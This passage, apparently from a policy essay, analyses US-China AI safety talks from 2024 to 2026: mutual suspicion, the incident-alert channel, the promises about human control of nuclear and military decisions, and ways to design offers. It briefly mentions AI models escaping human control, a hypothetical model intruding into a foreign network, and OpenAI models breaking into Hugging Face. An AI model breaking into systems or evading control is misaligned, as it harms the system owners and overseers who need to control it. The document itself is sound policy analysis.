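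McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up, which he considers reckless. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and extend the American lead from about eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four. He prefers this last option, which he calls "maximum pressure." He would still allow talks, as long as they covered only safety and not export controls. He expects that if China were far behind, it would want limits on American AI for its own protection, and would keep its side of a deal for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

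McGuire's evidence about 2024 is weaker than it looks. A government would complain about chip controls if it saw safety talks as a way to get chips, but also if it thought the controls showed that the other side was not interested in its safety. Geopolitechs agrees that many Americans found the Chinese delegation short of technical expertise, but adds that the American side had raised the possibility that China itself would misuse AI, which a Chinese delegate might have taken as an accusation.

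McGuire's remedy, a larger American lead, depends heavily on the deterrence model being right. If Beijing is more afraid than ambitious, a larger lead would confirm its fear, and Chinese leaders would put even more money into their own chips. The lead McGuire prefers is also about the same as the one in Anthropic's favored future, which Chinese media cite as proof of a plan to hold China down. He might reply that Beijing already believes this, so there is little trust left to lose.

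McGuire thinks China will accept limits only when it is far behind, while the Chinese observers described by Geopolitechs think the United States will offer them only when it isn't far ahead. If both are right, the two governments may never want a deal at the same time. For example, an eight-month US lead would make Washington interested but not Beijing, while a two-year lead would make Beijing interested but leave Washington thinking it could get its way without a deal. Neither claim is well established, though. Bessent said he was willing to talk because China was substantially behind, which is the opposite of what the Chinese observers would predict.

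### What feeds American suspicion

American distrust has grounds beyond McGuire's account of one meeting. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Anthropic has also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said, correctly, that many AI companies use distillation, though that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

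The episode makes it harder to win support for shared testing in Washington. Distillation requires only a model's answers, which a joint test would also produce. A few hundred answers would be of little use for training, but that may not reassure a senator who has just read about thousands of fake accounts.

Americans also have reason to wonder what Chinese officials mean by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the state uses it for political security as well. The China Media Project describes Chinese "AI safety" standards that require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first risk listed is violating "core socialist values," which includes undermining national unity. In a set of sample questions, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had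 signed a widely praised AI safety pledge contributed to the standards.

An American negotiator who agreed to "joint AI safety standards" might find that the Chinese side wanted them to include censorship. But a government that wants to control chatbots' output can also fear losing control of more powerful systems. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI showing that, as AI agents have spread, Chinese concern has shifted from the content AI produces to what it can do. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

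### Is China's new organization a bid for influence?

Some Americans view the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's safety overture, with much the same suspicion that Chinese writers have of proposals from Washington. The State Department has drafted a letter warning governments not to belong to both that organization and the US-led Pax Silica, which shows how seriously some officials take the rivalry.

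China does want influence. Thorbecke thinks that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power. In a People's Daily Online article, the law professor Zhang Linghan describes China's approach as a third option for developing countries, distinct from the European and American models. The article also gives examples of Chinese technology abroad, such as translation software for earthquake relief in Myanmar and a weather-warning system for Djibouti. Governments that rely on Chinese AI may well find it convenient to follow Chinese standards too.

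The organization's safety aims may still be sincere. China has for decades presented itself as a voice for developing countries, and Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts fear a two-power deal with Washington would damage that standing. Beijing would therefore have a reason to prefer a broad organization even if the United States had never founded a rival coalition. Anthropic's paper likewise says democracies should lead in AI so they can shape the rules and norms, and few Americans would take that as proof that Anthropic's concern about safety is fake.

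Washington could fairly ask Beijing to meet the second condition Yuyuan Tantian set for Americans. If the organization's rules bind Chinese developers as strictly as they bind everyone else, the charge that it is merely a bid for influence becomes much weaker.

### People who take the danger seriously

Many Chinese statements suggest that Beijing doesn't see AI safety only as an American trick. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects some of them. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must always be able to press the stop button. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino," an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. The Carnegie Endowment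 (2025) reports that China launched its own counterpart to Western AI safety institutes in February 2025.

MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race toward superhuman AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations. Many come from speeches to foreign audiences and carried little risk for the speakers. One of the scientists quoted, Zeng Yi, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. He was probably sincere, but the pause would mostly have stopped American companies.

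Chinese warnings about AI are more convincing when they are addressed to a Chinese audience than to a foreign one. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, called for more government oversight of AI and said that AI directly threatened the party's control. He had no obvious reason to be trying to please Americans, and a party that fears losing power has a selfish reason to want AI under control. But he may have been thinking more of dissent than of AI escaping human control, and more oversight would not necessarily involve cooperating with the United States.

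Chinese readers haven't always been hostile to Amodei. In January he published an essay on the dangers of AI that described the Chinese Communist Party as a serious threat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential Chinese technology account still summarized it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant." His September essay got a much worse reception. The distillation accusations, Mythos and Anthropic's paper about keeping ahead of China came between the two essays, and the second appeared less than two weeks before a summit. The comparison isn't exact, because technology bloggers and the Foreign Ministry judge essays differently, but it suggests that Chinese readers can take an American's fear of AI seriously even when he is hostile to their government.

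Some American evidence also suggests that Washington wants more than containment. Bessent sought talks with China, whereas a government that wanted only containment could rely on export controls, which don't require China's consent. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to them.

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal at least as firmly as Beijing did. On September 14, the day the Foreign Ministry criticized the essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrails America needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." In a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive put on speaker for an audience, he also said that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. His rejection suggests that the essay was not Washington's plan for holding China back.

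### Belief, bargaining or a message for home?

A hostile statement about the other side's safety proposals can be sincere, a way to get better terms, or a performance for voters or party colleagues. These motives often overlap, but they should leave different traces:

| Evidence | A sincere belief | A bargaining position | A message for home |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials say privately | The same accusation | The same demands, with room to trade | Something friendlier |
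| What happens if the other side meets a condition | Suspicion eases slowly | A deal, or a higher price | The public tone hardly changes |
| When the statement comes | After the other side does something threatening | Shortly before talks | During trouble at home |
| How versions for different readers compare | They agree | The toughest version reaches the rival | The toughest version stays at home |

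Yuyuan Tantian's post looks mostly like bargaining. It appeared shortly before the expected talks, set conditions and offered something in return. The two governments then held their dialogue in September, although Washington had announced no audit of Anthropic like the one the post demanded. Beijing could say those talks weren't yet "substantive," the word in Bloomberg's translation, but it evidently hadn't meant the condition as an absolute bar. The post was also written for Chinese readers and included a long, unflattering story about an American company. They didn't need that story to understand the conditions, so some of it was probably meant for a domestic audience.

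It is harder to tell whether Xi believed his 2023 remark about encirclement. Speaking to political delegates in Beijing, he blamed the West for "unprecedented severe challenges" to China's development, which a leader might do to deflect responsibility for a weak economy. But Washington had banned exports of high-end AI chips to China five months earlier, so he also had a recent reason to believe what he said.

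Sincerity is easier to detect in people who gain little by speaking. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He also wrote that he had no choice but to join the AI race because other companies would continue without him. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him cutting one thought short because he was worried about the censors, a detail that state propaganda would be unlikely to include. Xiao's criticism is consistent across audiences. The Center for International Security and Strategy, where she works, published her article in Chinese and English, and each version describes growing contradictions in both governments' policies.

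American statements need the same scrutiny. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of the AI company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen used the fear of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. Both men may have been sincere, but both had money at stake. Trump's boasts about needing no guardrails look more like a message for a domestic audience, because his officials were quietly discussing guardrails with China at the time, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But he and his officials may simply have disagreed.

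McGuire appears sincere, and his claim is specific enough to test. If China mainly wants technology from safety talks, it should lose interest when Washington takes chips off the agenda, and it should keep sending diplomats rather than engineers. If Chinese delegates brought test results and questions about loss of control, he would have good reason to reconsider.

Washington could test Beijing's position by making an offer that meets Cai's conditions. It would propose to exchange incident reports on equal terms, limit the exchange to a short list of dangers chosen by both sides, and promise not to use it to justify new restrictions on Chinese models. A Chinese government that sincerely feared American rules should find that offer less threatening than earlier ones. If Beijing repeated the same accusations, and its diplomats were no warmer in private, then fear of American rules was probably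 not its main objection.

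## What do the US-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show?

Less than four weeks after Yuyuan Tantian accused Americans of trying to impose their own order on AI, China and the United States agreed to keep talking about the technology and to warn each other when something went wrong with it. The accusation evidently didn't prevent an agreement, but the agreement required very little of either side, and the two governments described it in different words.

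### Two complaints in Geneva

The first official AI talks came out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and each government published its own summary the next day. According to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC," but they didn't explain what misuse they meant. The Chinese had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

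Neither delegation was well placed to give the other what it wanted. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, but the Commerce Department ran the chip controls. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, through its department for North America and Oceania. McGuire later complained that Beijing had sent diplomats to meet technical experts. This is only partly right, because Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator among the Chinese participants, though in supporting roles.

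Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. If so, both could have been sincere and still been disappointed. The Chinese wanted a sign that relations were improving but were accused of misusing AI, while the Americans wanted to discuss safety but heard complaints about chips.

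### A promise about nuclear weapons, then a long gap

Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

The promise is weak evidence of good intentions, because an ambitious leader has as much reason as a frightened one to keep control of his nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to check, since neither country is likely to let the other examine its command systems. It may still be useful if it gives officials on both sides an argument against anyone who wants to automate a launch.

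After Trump returned to office in 2025, many people expected the AI talks to resume, but Geopolitechs describes his government as lukewarm about them. The two countries argued mostly about chips instead. Both sides had said at the end of the Geneva meeting that they wanted to continue, but the talks could lapse without either side rejecting them.

### How the talks resumed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced it, but Trump and Bessent had discussed the idea in interviews. Trump told Fox News it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other," and a moment later said "we want to have some guardrails." Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from groups such as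 terrorists. He also mentioned the big jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos represented.

On August 25 the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, brought together about 40 Chinese and Americans in Beijing, including officials, scholars and business people. The participants called for cooperation on AI and other subjects, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Five days later Yuyuan Tantian, a different part of the Chinese state, attacked the American AI company Anthropic.

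The first official session took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, as part of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade despite its headline, and mentions AI only in one short sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva. Perhaps the ministry meant the first under the new arrangement.

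The change of officials may matter more than the label. Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024, but the people in charge in 2026 were also negotiating tariffs. That makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on something else, and it gives Americans who share McGuire's views a reason to worry that Beijing will ask for chips in return for cooperating on safety.

Bessent concentrated that weekend on setting up the incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Talks?"), that there wasn't time for much else and that the two governments had left the specific problems for November.

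### One agreement, two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published a list of results late that night, and Beijing published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. The American list said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," with the next exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese list called it an "AI Dialogue," with the next exchange "in November 2026." Both lists included a channel for communicating about incidents.

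The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. That agreement isn't among the eight results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. Xinhua's Japanese-language service (2026) reported that on September 28 Guo said China was willing to continue the "AI" dialogue and stressed the central role of the United Nations. The next day, Trump signed an executive order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence," according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

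AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An American official who took the word literally might decide that an ordinary model breaking into a bank wasn't an "SI incident." Nobody seems to intend that reading, and Beijing probably just let Trump use his term while it kept using its own. This helped both leaders, because Trump could tell Americans that China had accepted his term, and Xi didn't have to be seen adopting an American definition, which was close to what Yuyuan Tantian had complained about in August.

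A more serious problem is that, as Berkowitz points out, it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until officials agree on what an alert means, it could be misunderstood, as Brezhnev's warning was in 1973.

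### Bessent's account of a military promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. The mood was friendly, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump publicly opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi publicly urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

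The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions."

Those are two different promises. A drone that picked its own target would break the first but might not break the second, depending on what counts as major. Later in the interview, Bessent spoke only of major operations.

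Caixin's headline about the meeting was that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Xi had been saying this since July, and it isn't specifically about military AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

Bessent may have accurately described something Xi said in private, or he may have reported a general remark as a commitment. If Xi made the promise only in private, he could break it without much consequence because Beijing could deny that he made it, so the Pentagon would be unwise to rely on it in its planning.

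### Did the November session take place?

As of December 5, 2026, there is no clear public evidence that the AI session promised for November took place. On November 17, it was still expected. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that it was scheduled for November but didn't say whether it had happened. Officials may have met quietly. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent had also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted that meeting as the promised session.

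Beijing disclosed more about the trade talks. According to Ng, the Commerce Ministry announced on November 19 that a new Board of Trade had first met, by video, six days earlier, and that a working group on agriculture would follow. This makes it somewhat more likely that the AI session was late, because Beijing would have had little reason to announce one meeting and hide the other. But it may have kept an AI meeting quiet because the ways an AI model can escape its developers are harder to discuss publicly than soybean purchases.

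The two governments published no results from a November session. The person who told Yuyuan Tantian that time was short in September had expected the November session to cover specifics. The account listed some of them: a shared scale for judging AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and consequences for a country that failed to report one. Abiri wanted the governments to also discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

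### Hostile acts close to friendly ones

| Friendly step | Hostile act or statement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| August 25: party officials host Americans in Beijing | August 30: Yuyuan Tantian attacks Anthropic | 5 days after |
| September 20: AI talks in New York | September 8: US agencies accuse Chinese developers of malicious distillation | 12 days before |
| November 19: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | November 16: Washington tightens chip restrictions | 3 days before |
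| November 19: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | November 24: Caixin reports new US export blacklistings | 5 days after |

The November 16 restrictions covered both the chips and the overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The blacklist reported on November 24 included Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. Someone in Beijing who already believed that Washington talks about safety while holding China back would have seen this timing as proof.

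A less sinister explanation is that the Treasury Department runs the talks while the Commerce Department runs the chip controls. Bessent had spoken of differences between the two departments over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Commerce also had a reason to act that was unrelated to the summit, since the November measures came during a scandal in which spying allegations had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. Robert Jervis argued that governments see their rivals as more unified and calculating than they are. American officials could make the same mistake about Yuyuan Tantian and the party's International Department.

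Chen Xia's prediction that containment would resume after the midterm elections was at most half right. Washington tightened its controls thirteen days after the vote, but Trump still flew to Shenzhen, and his officials still wanted AI talks.

Beijing reacted mildly to a related American move, an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries. On November 16 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the agreement would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticized "closed and exclusive small circles" but otherwise said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting, according to China News Service (2026).

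Both governments kept their disputes over technology from ending the talks, which doesn't usually happen in a spiral. A slower spiral could still be under way in the chip industry. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. A frightened government would do that, but so would an ambitious one that wanted to escape American pressure.

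Pressure has not produced the real limits on Chinese AI that McGuire wanted. His supporters could say that it worked, since China kept talking while the controls tightened, but Beijing might well have accepted an incident channel without any pressure.

### Why did harsh words come before a deal?

Yuyuan Tantian's article after the September summit was very different from its August post. This time the writers spoke to people who work on AI in both countries, including a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. They reported that cooperation looked more likely than a few months earlier, and that both governments were willing. The first item they proposed for November was an agreement on which risks are serious, which had also been their first condition in August. They did not repeat their other condition, that Washington investigate and audit its own companies.

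The timing is equally consistent with two explanations. One is bargaining, in which a negotiator makes two demands, gets a meeting, and keeps pressing the more realistic one. The other is that the state broadcaster wanted to sound friendlier after its president's successful visit to Washington, and nobody had planned the August post as an opening bid.

Domestic messaging explains less. In Erin Baggott Carter's account of earlier quarrels, Chinese officials were belligerent in public and cooperative in private. But in 2026 Beijing cooperated in public. The Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May before the White House did, Xinhua listed it among the results of the September visit, and Xi called openly for joint work on safety. Beijing could have kept quiet if public cooperation seriously damaged the story that China is being encircled. Perhaps talks and an emergency channel don't damage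 that story much, because a leader can say he is talking to a hostile power because it is dangerous. A joint limit on AI would be a harder test of whether the story can survive public cooperation.

AI itself may have changed what the governments wanted. Mythos appeared in the spring, and Bessent mentioned it when he explained the new talks. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation. The agreement was about incidents, and Yuyuan Tantian wrote afterward about models escaping human control. Fear of the technology would explain why both governments became interested in talks at about the same time despite still distrusting each other. But it doesn't explain the insults, so it is more convincing combined with the bargaining explanation than on its own.

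### What Trump's resistance suggests

Trump fits Carter's pattern better than Xi does. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Trump as resisting curbs during the September visit while Xi urged safeguards. Yet in the talks that day, Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should cooperate more on it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). His tougher public position was probably meant for his own voters.

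However, this version of Trump's private remarks probably came from the Chinese government. Sputnik's summary of what Xi said closely matches the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Beijing had reason to make Trump sound agreeable, since that would suggest to Chinese readers that Xi's visit had succeeded. Only an American record of the conversation, or a leak, could show how warm Trump really was.

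Trump may also have meant what he said in public. He opposed curbs on American AI, and he signed none. A dialogue and an emergency channel don't prevent any company from building anything, so he could support both without contradicting himself. The military promise would be a real limit, but he could have thought the United States would keep humans in charge of major operations anyway. If so, he wasn't hiding a wish for AI limits from his supporters, and a Chinese negotiator who assumed he was might hold out for a concession that was never available.

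The president's public attacks on safety rules could still have helped him bargain, whatever he believed. A president who seems reluctant to discuss safety can ask for something in return for agreeing to, and Chinese officials would find it harder to claim that he was desperate. The attacks also made the offer look less like an American plot, because a government trying to trap China with safety rules would not normally have its president criticize them in public.

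### Why the record proves little

The governments may have agreed on AI mainly because they were getting along better. The September visit also produced tariff cuts, a longer trade truce and a plan for the two militaries to communicate in a crisis. AI could have been one more item that made the visit look successful. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in mid-December to discuss trade again. If the trade talks fail and the AI talks continue, that would be better evidence that both governments value the AI talks for their own sake.

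There is also only one pair of leaders to observe, and both say the relationship depends on them personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." A Chinese official who doubts that American promises will last could take that as confirmation.

So far neither government has had to do anything difficult. Suppose an American official is 80 percent sure that Beijing is hostile, and thinks that 90 percent of hostile governments and 95 percent of benign ones would agree to an incident channel. Beijing's agreement should lower his suspicion only to 79 percent. Now suppose a Chinese model breaks into a foreign network, and American agencies find out without Beijing's knowledge. If he thinks 10 percent of hostile governments and 40 percent of benign ones would report the accident, a report from Beijing would lower his suspicion to 49 percent, and silence would raise it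 to 85 percent.

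## How could an AI safety offer be made harder to portray as hostile?

A government can make its offer harder to portray as a trap, though it can't stop a rival's state media from calling it one. Several American and Chinese writers suggested ways to write such an offer for the 2026 AI talks, and most thought it should require very little of either side.

### Safety without a bargain

Each government could make AI safer for its own benefit, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). The two countries would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Neither would owe the other anything in return. Americans could also learn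 from China, which has spent four years building a system for registering and testing AI models.

Sheehan doesn't expect the talks to create trust. An American who hears that Beijing takes a danger "very seriously" can't just believe it. But after enough technical discussion, he can often tell whether the Chinese have thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards, because understanding is harder to fake than concern. He still learns little about whether China would exploit a lead, since an ambitious government also needs to understand its own models.

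The parallel approach is hard to portray as a trap because it gives the other side nothing to sign. It also suits a leader who gains from saying that foreigners are surrounding the country, because he can present his safety rules as his own idea. But he could still suspect that the talks are a way to gather intelligence, since their purpose is to exchange information.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want a modest technical exchange, with an agenda that excludes export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nearly all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its companies. A ban on open models could hurt China far more than the US even if its terms were the same for both countries,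 much as Open Skies would have exposed more Soviet secrets than American ones.

The 2024 US-China statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons has been cited as a useful result. Both governments already wanted this, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. Announcements like this are safe for both sides, but they give neither much reason to trust the other.

### Which research is safest to share?

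Even a modest exchange can leak something valuable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers of working with a rival: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

They judge research on verification and writing shared protocols less difficult than the other areas. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers that trained it. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is more difficult because a partner could misuse the computers or hide a flaw in the software. Evaluations are also more difficult because a method for finding out what a model can do may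 also help it do more. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also improved performance on many tasks.

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want the two countries to compare tests for extreme dangers, and the Carnegie Endowment recommends starting there. Testing addresses dangers that both governments recognize, but it is also one of the areas where a rival could learn the most. As a reasonable compromise, each side could say which dangers it tests for and what result would make it delay a release, while keeping its best testing methods to itself.

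Sheehan would decide which techniques to share by weighing their safety gains against their capability gains. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Washington should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sound, but nobody can reliably measure either gain in advance.

The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues is based on expert judgment, not an experiment, and it covers research on verification, which is easier to accept than inspection itself. Even so, a partner who helped design the checks could build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods openly and paying people to find flaws.

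### Who writes the agenda, and how ambitious should it be?

Xiao would divide the talks by type of danger. To prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, the two governments could name critical infrastructure that needs protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyberattacks. Technical experts could meet regularly to compare how they test models and report malfunctions. Officials could also discuss how to protect children and help workers whose jobs AI changes. Xiao thinks these may be the least sensitive subjects.

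She criticizes Beijing for not publishing an agenda of its own, which lets Americans shape the discussion. Washington could ask China to propose half of the topics, which would make it harder for Chinese commentators to call the talks an American attempt to impose rules. A promise not to attack a power station with AI would still be hard to check, since attackers hide who they are.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a much more ambitious plan in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It wanted the September talks to consider how to "pace the frontier," meaning to moderate the speed of AI development so that safety research can keep up. The phrase comes from an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The center also proposed an emergency phone line, a working group, a joint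 commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by both presidents.

Its cleverest proposal is for the two countries to define a "genuine security threat" from AI. Yuyuan Tantian had made that its first condition for serious talks, so Beijing could hardly call it a hostile demand. Any discussion of the speed of AI development is much easier to attack, because a slowdown might preserve the American lead. American officials were wary of a slowdown too. On September 8, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

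| Design | Accusation it makes harder | What a suspicious rival could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | The offer is a trap, since there is nothing to sign | The talks are a way to collect intelligence |
| Technical exchange without chips or open models | The talks are a way to restrict Chinese companies | The chip controls already do that |
| Xiao's agenda, partly written by China | Washington is imposing its own rules | Nobody can check promises about cyberattacks |
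| Pacing the frontier, with a joint definition of danger | Safety is an excuse for commercial competition | A slowdown would keep China behind |

None of these designs removes the fear that whoever wins the AI race will dominate everyone else. Removing that fear would probably take something as drastic as a foreclosure guarantee.

### Choices with some history behind them

The country with more to hide shouldn't have to disclose first, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials start by explaining how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and let the Chinese ask questions. That would be a good first step because Washington would share embarrassing information before asking for any.

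Later steps have to involve more risk than the first ones. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends starting with low-risk information sharing and building up to real technical and political cooperation. Gorbachev won over the Americans in roughly this way, and briefings alone would probably have convinced very few of them.

Bunn and Holloway's Cold War cases give some support for making an offer privately first. A private offer lets the receiver ask for changes before its state media have taken a position. But a small offer can survive early publicity. On September 20, 2026, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The next day, Beijing still hadn't said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within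 a week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that both sides had agreed. A limit on AI development would give critics much more to attack, so it would probably need a longer private stage.

Scientists can start work before officials are ready. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, says that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting unofficially to discuss subjects ranging from loss of control to the meaning of technical terms. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents and suggested leaving novel ideas to such meetings, ordinary product reliability to standards bodies, and tests for national security dangers to officials. This division of work is sensible, though the documents they compared date from 2024 or earlier and include an important American order that Trump has since rescinded.

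Governments can still end such contacts, as the nuclear laboratories' experience shows. Chinese officials may also want political agreement before technical details. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Joel Wuthnow observes that Americans tend to value concrete steps, while the Chinese side focuses more on principles. He thinks scholars' proposals for hotlines will have little influence on the Chinese bureaucracy without a prior political consensus. So scientists could usefully draft a definition of an AI incident, but they would need a minister in each government who wanted one. MacCarthy and Schonander propose putting senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation.

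### Choices with little evidence so far

The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met Yuyuan Tantian's demand that American rules bind American companies first. The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models, while leaving Chinese open models out of its testing framework. Illinois will also require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

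Washington could therefore argue that US companies face stricter rules than Chinese ones. But the federal framework is secret, so Chinese officials can't check what it requires. Publishing it would be an easy way to strengthen the argument, though nobody knows whether that would satisfy Beijing.

A neutral host may help scientists more than officials. Xiao recommends meeting virtually or in third countries because researchers worry that joining talks could make later travel harder. For officials, the only two meetings to compare are one in Geneva, which produced complaints, and one in New York, which led to an incident channel. So much else had changed between them that the location may not have mattered, but the comparison doesn't suggest that officials need neutral ground.

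A host could also run tests itself, so that neither country saw the other's questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on ways to keep test data private during an evaluation. Both governments would still have to trust the host not to share what it learned.

The United States and China have only partly tried separating AI safety from trade. Stanciuc reports that the American proposal in September left out chip controls. However, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying the dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. A collapse in the trade talks could therefore end the AI talks too.

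A separate forum might not last either. Beijing suspended talks on avoiding military accidents at sea and in the air after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Those talks had nothing to do with trade. Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting is also unproven, since the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the chip controls that preceded it.

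### Revising an offer of an incident channel

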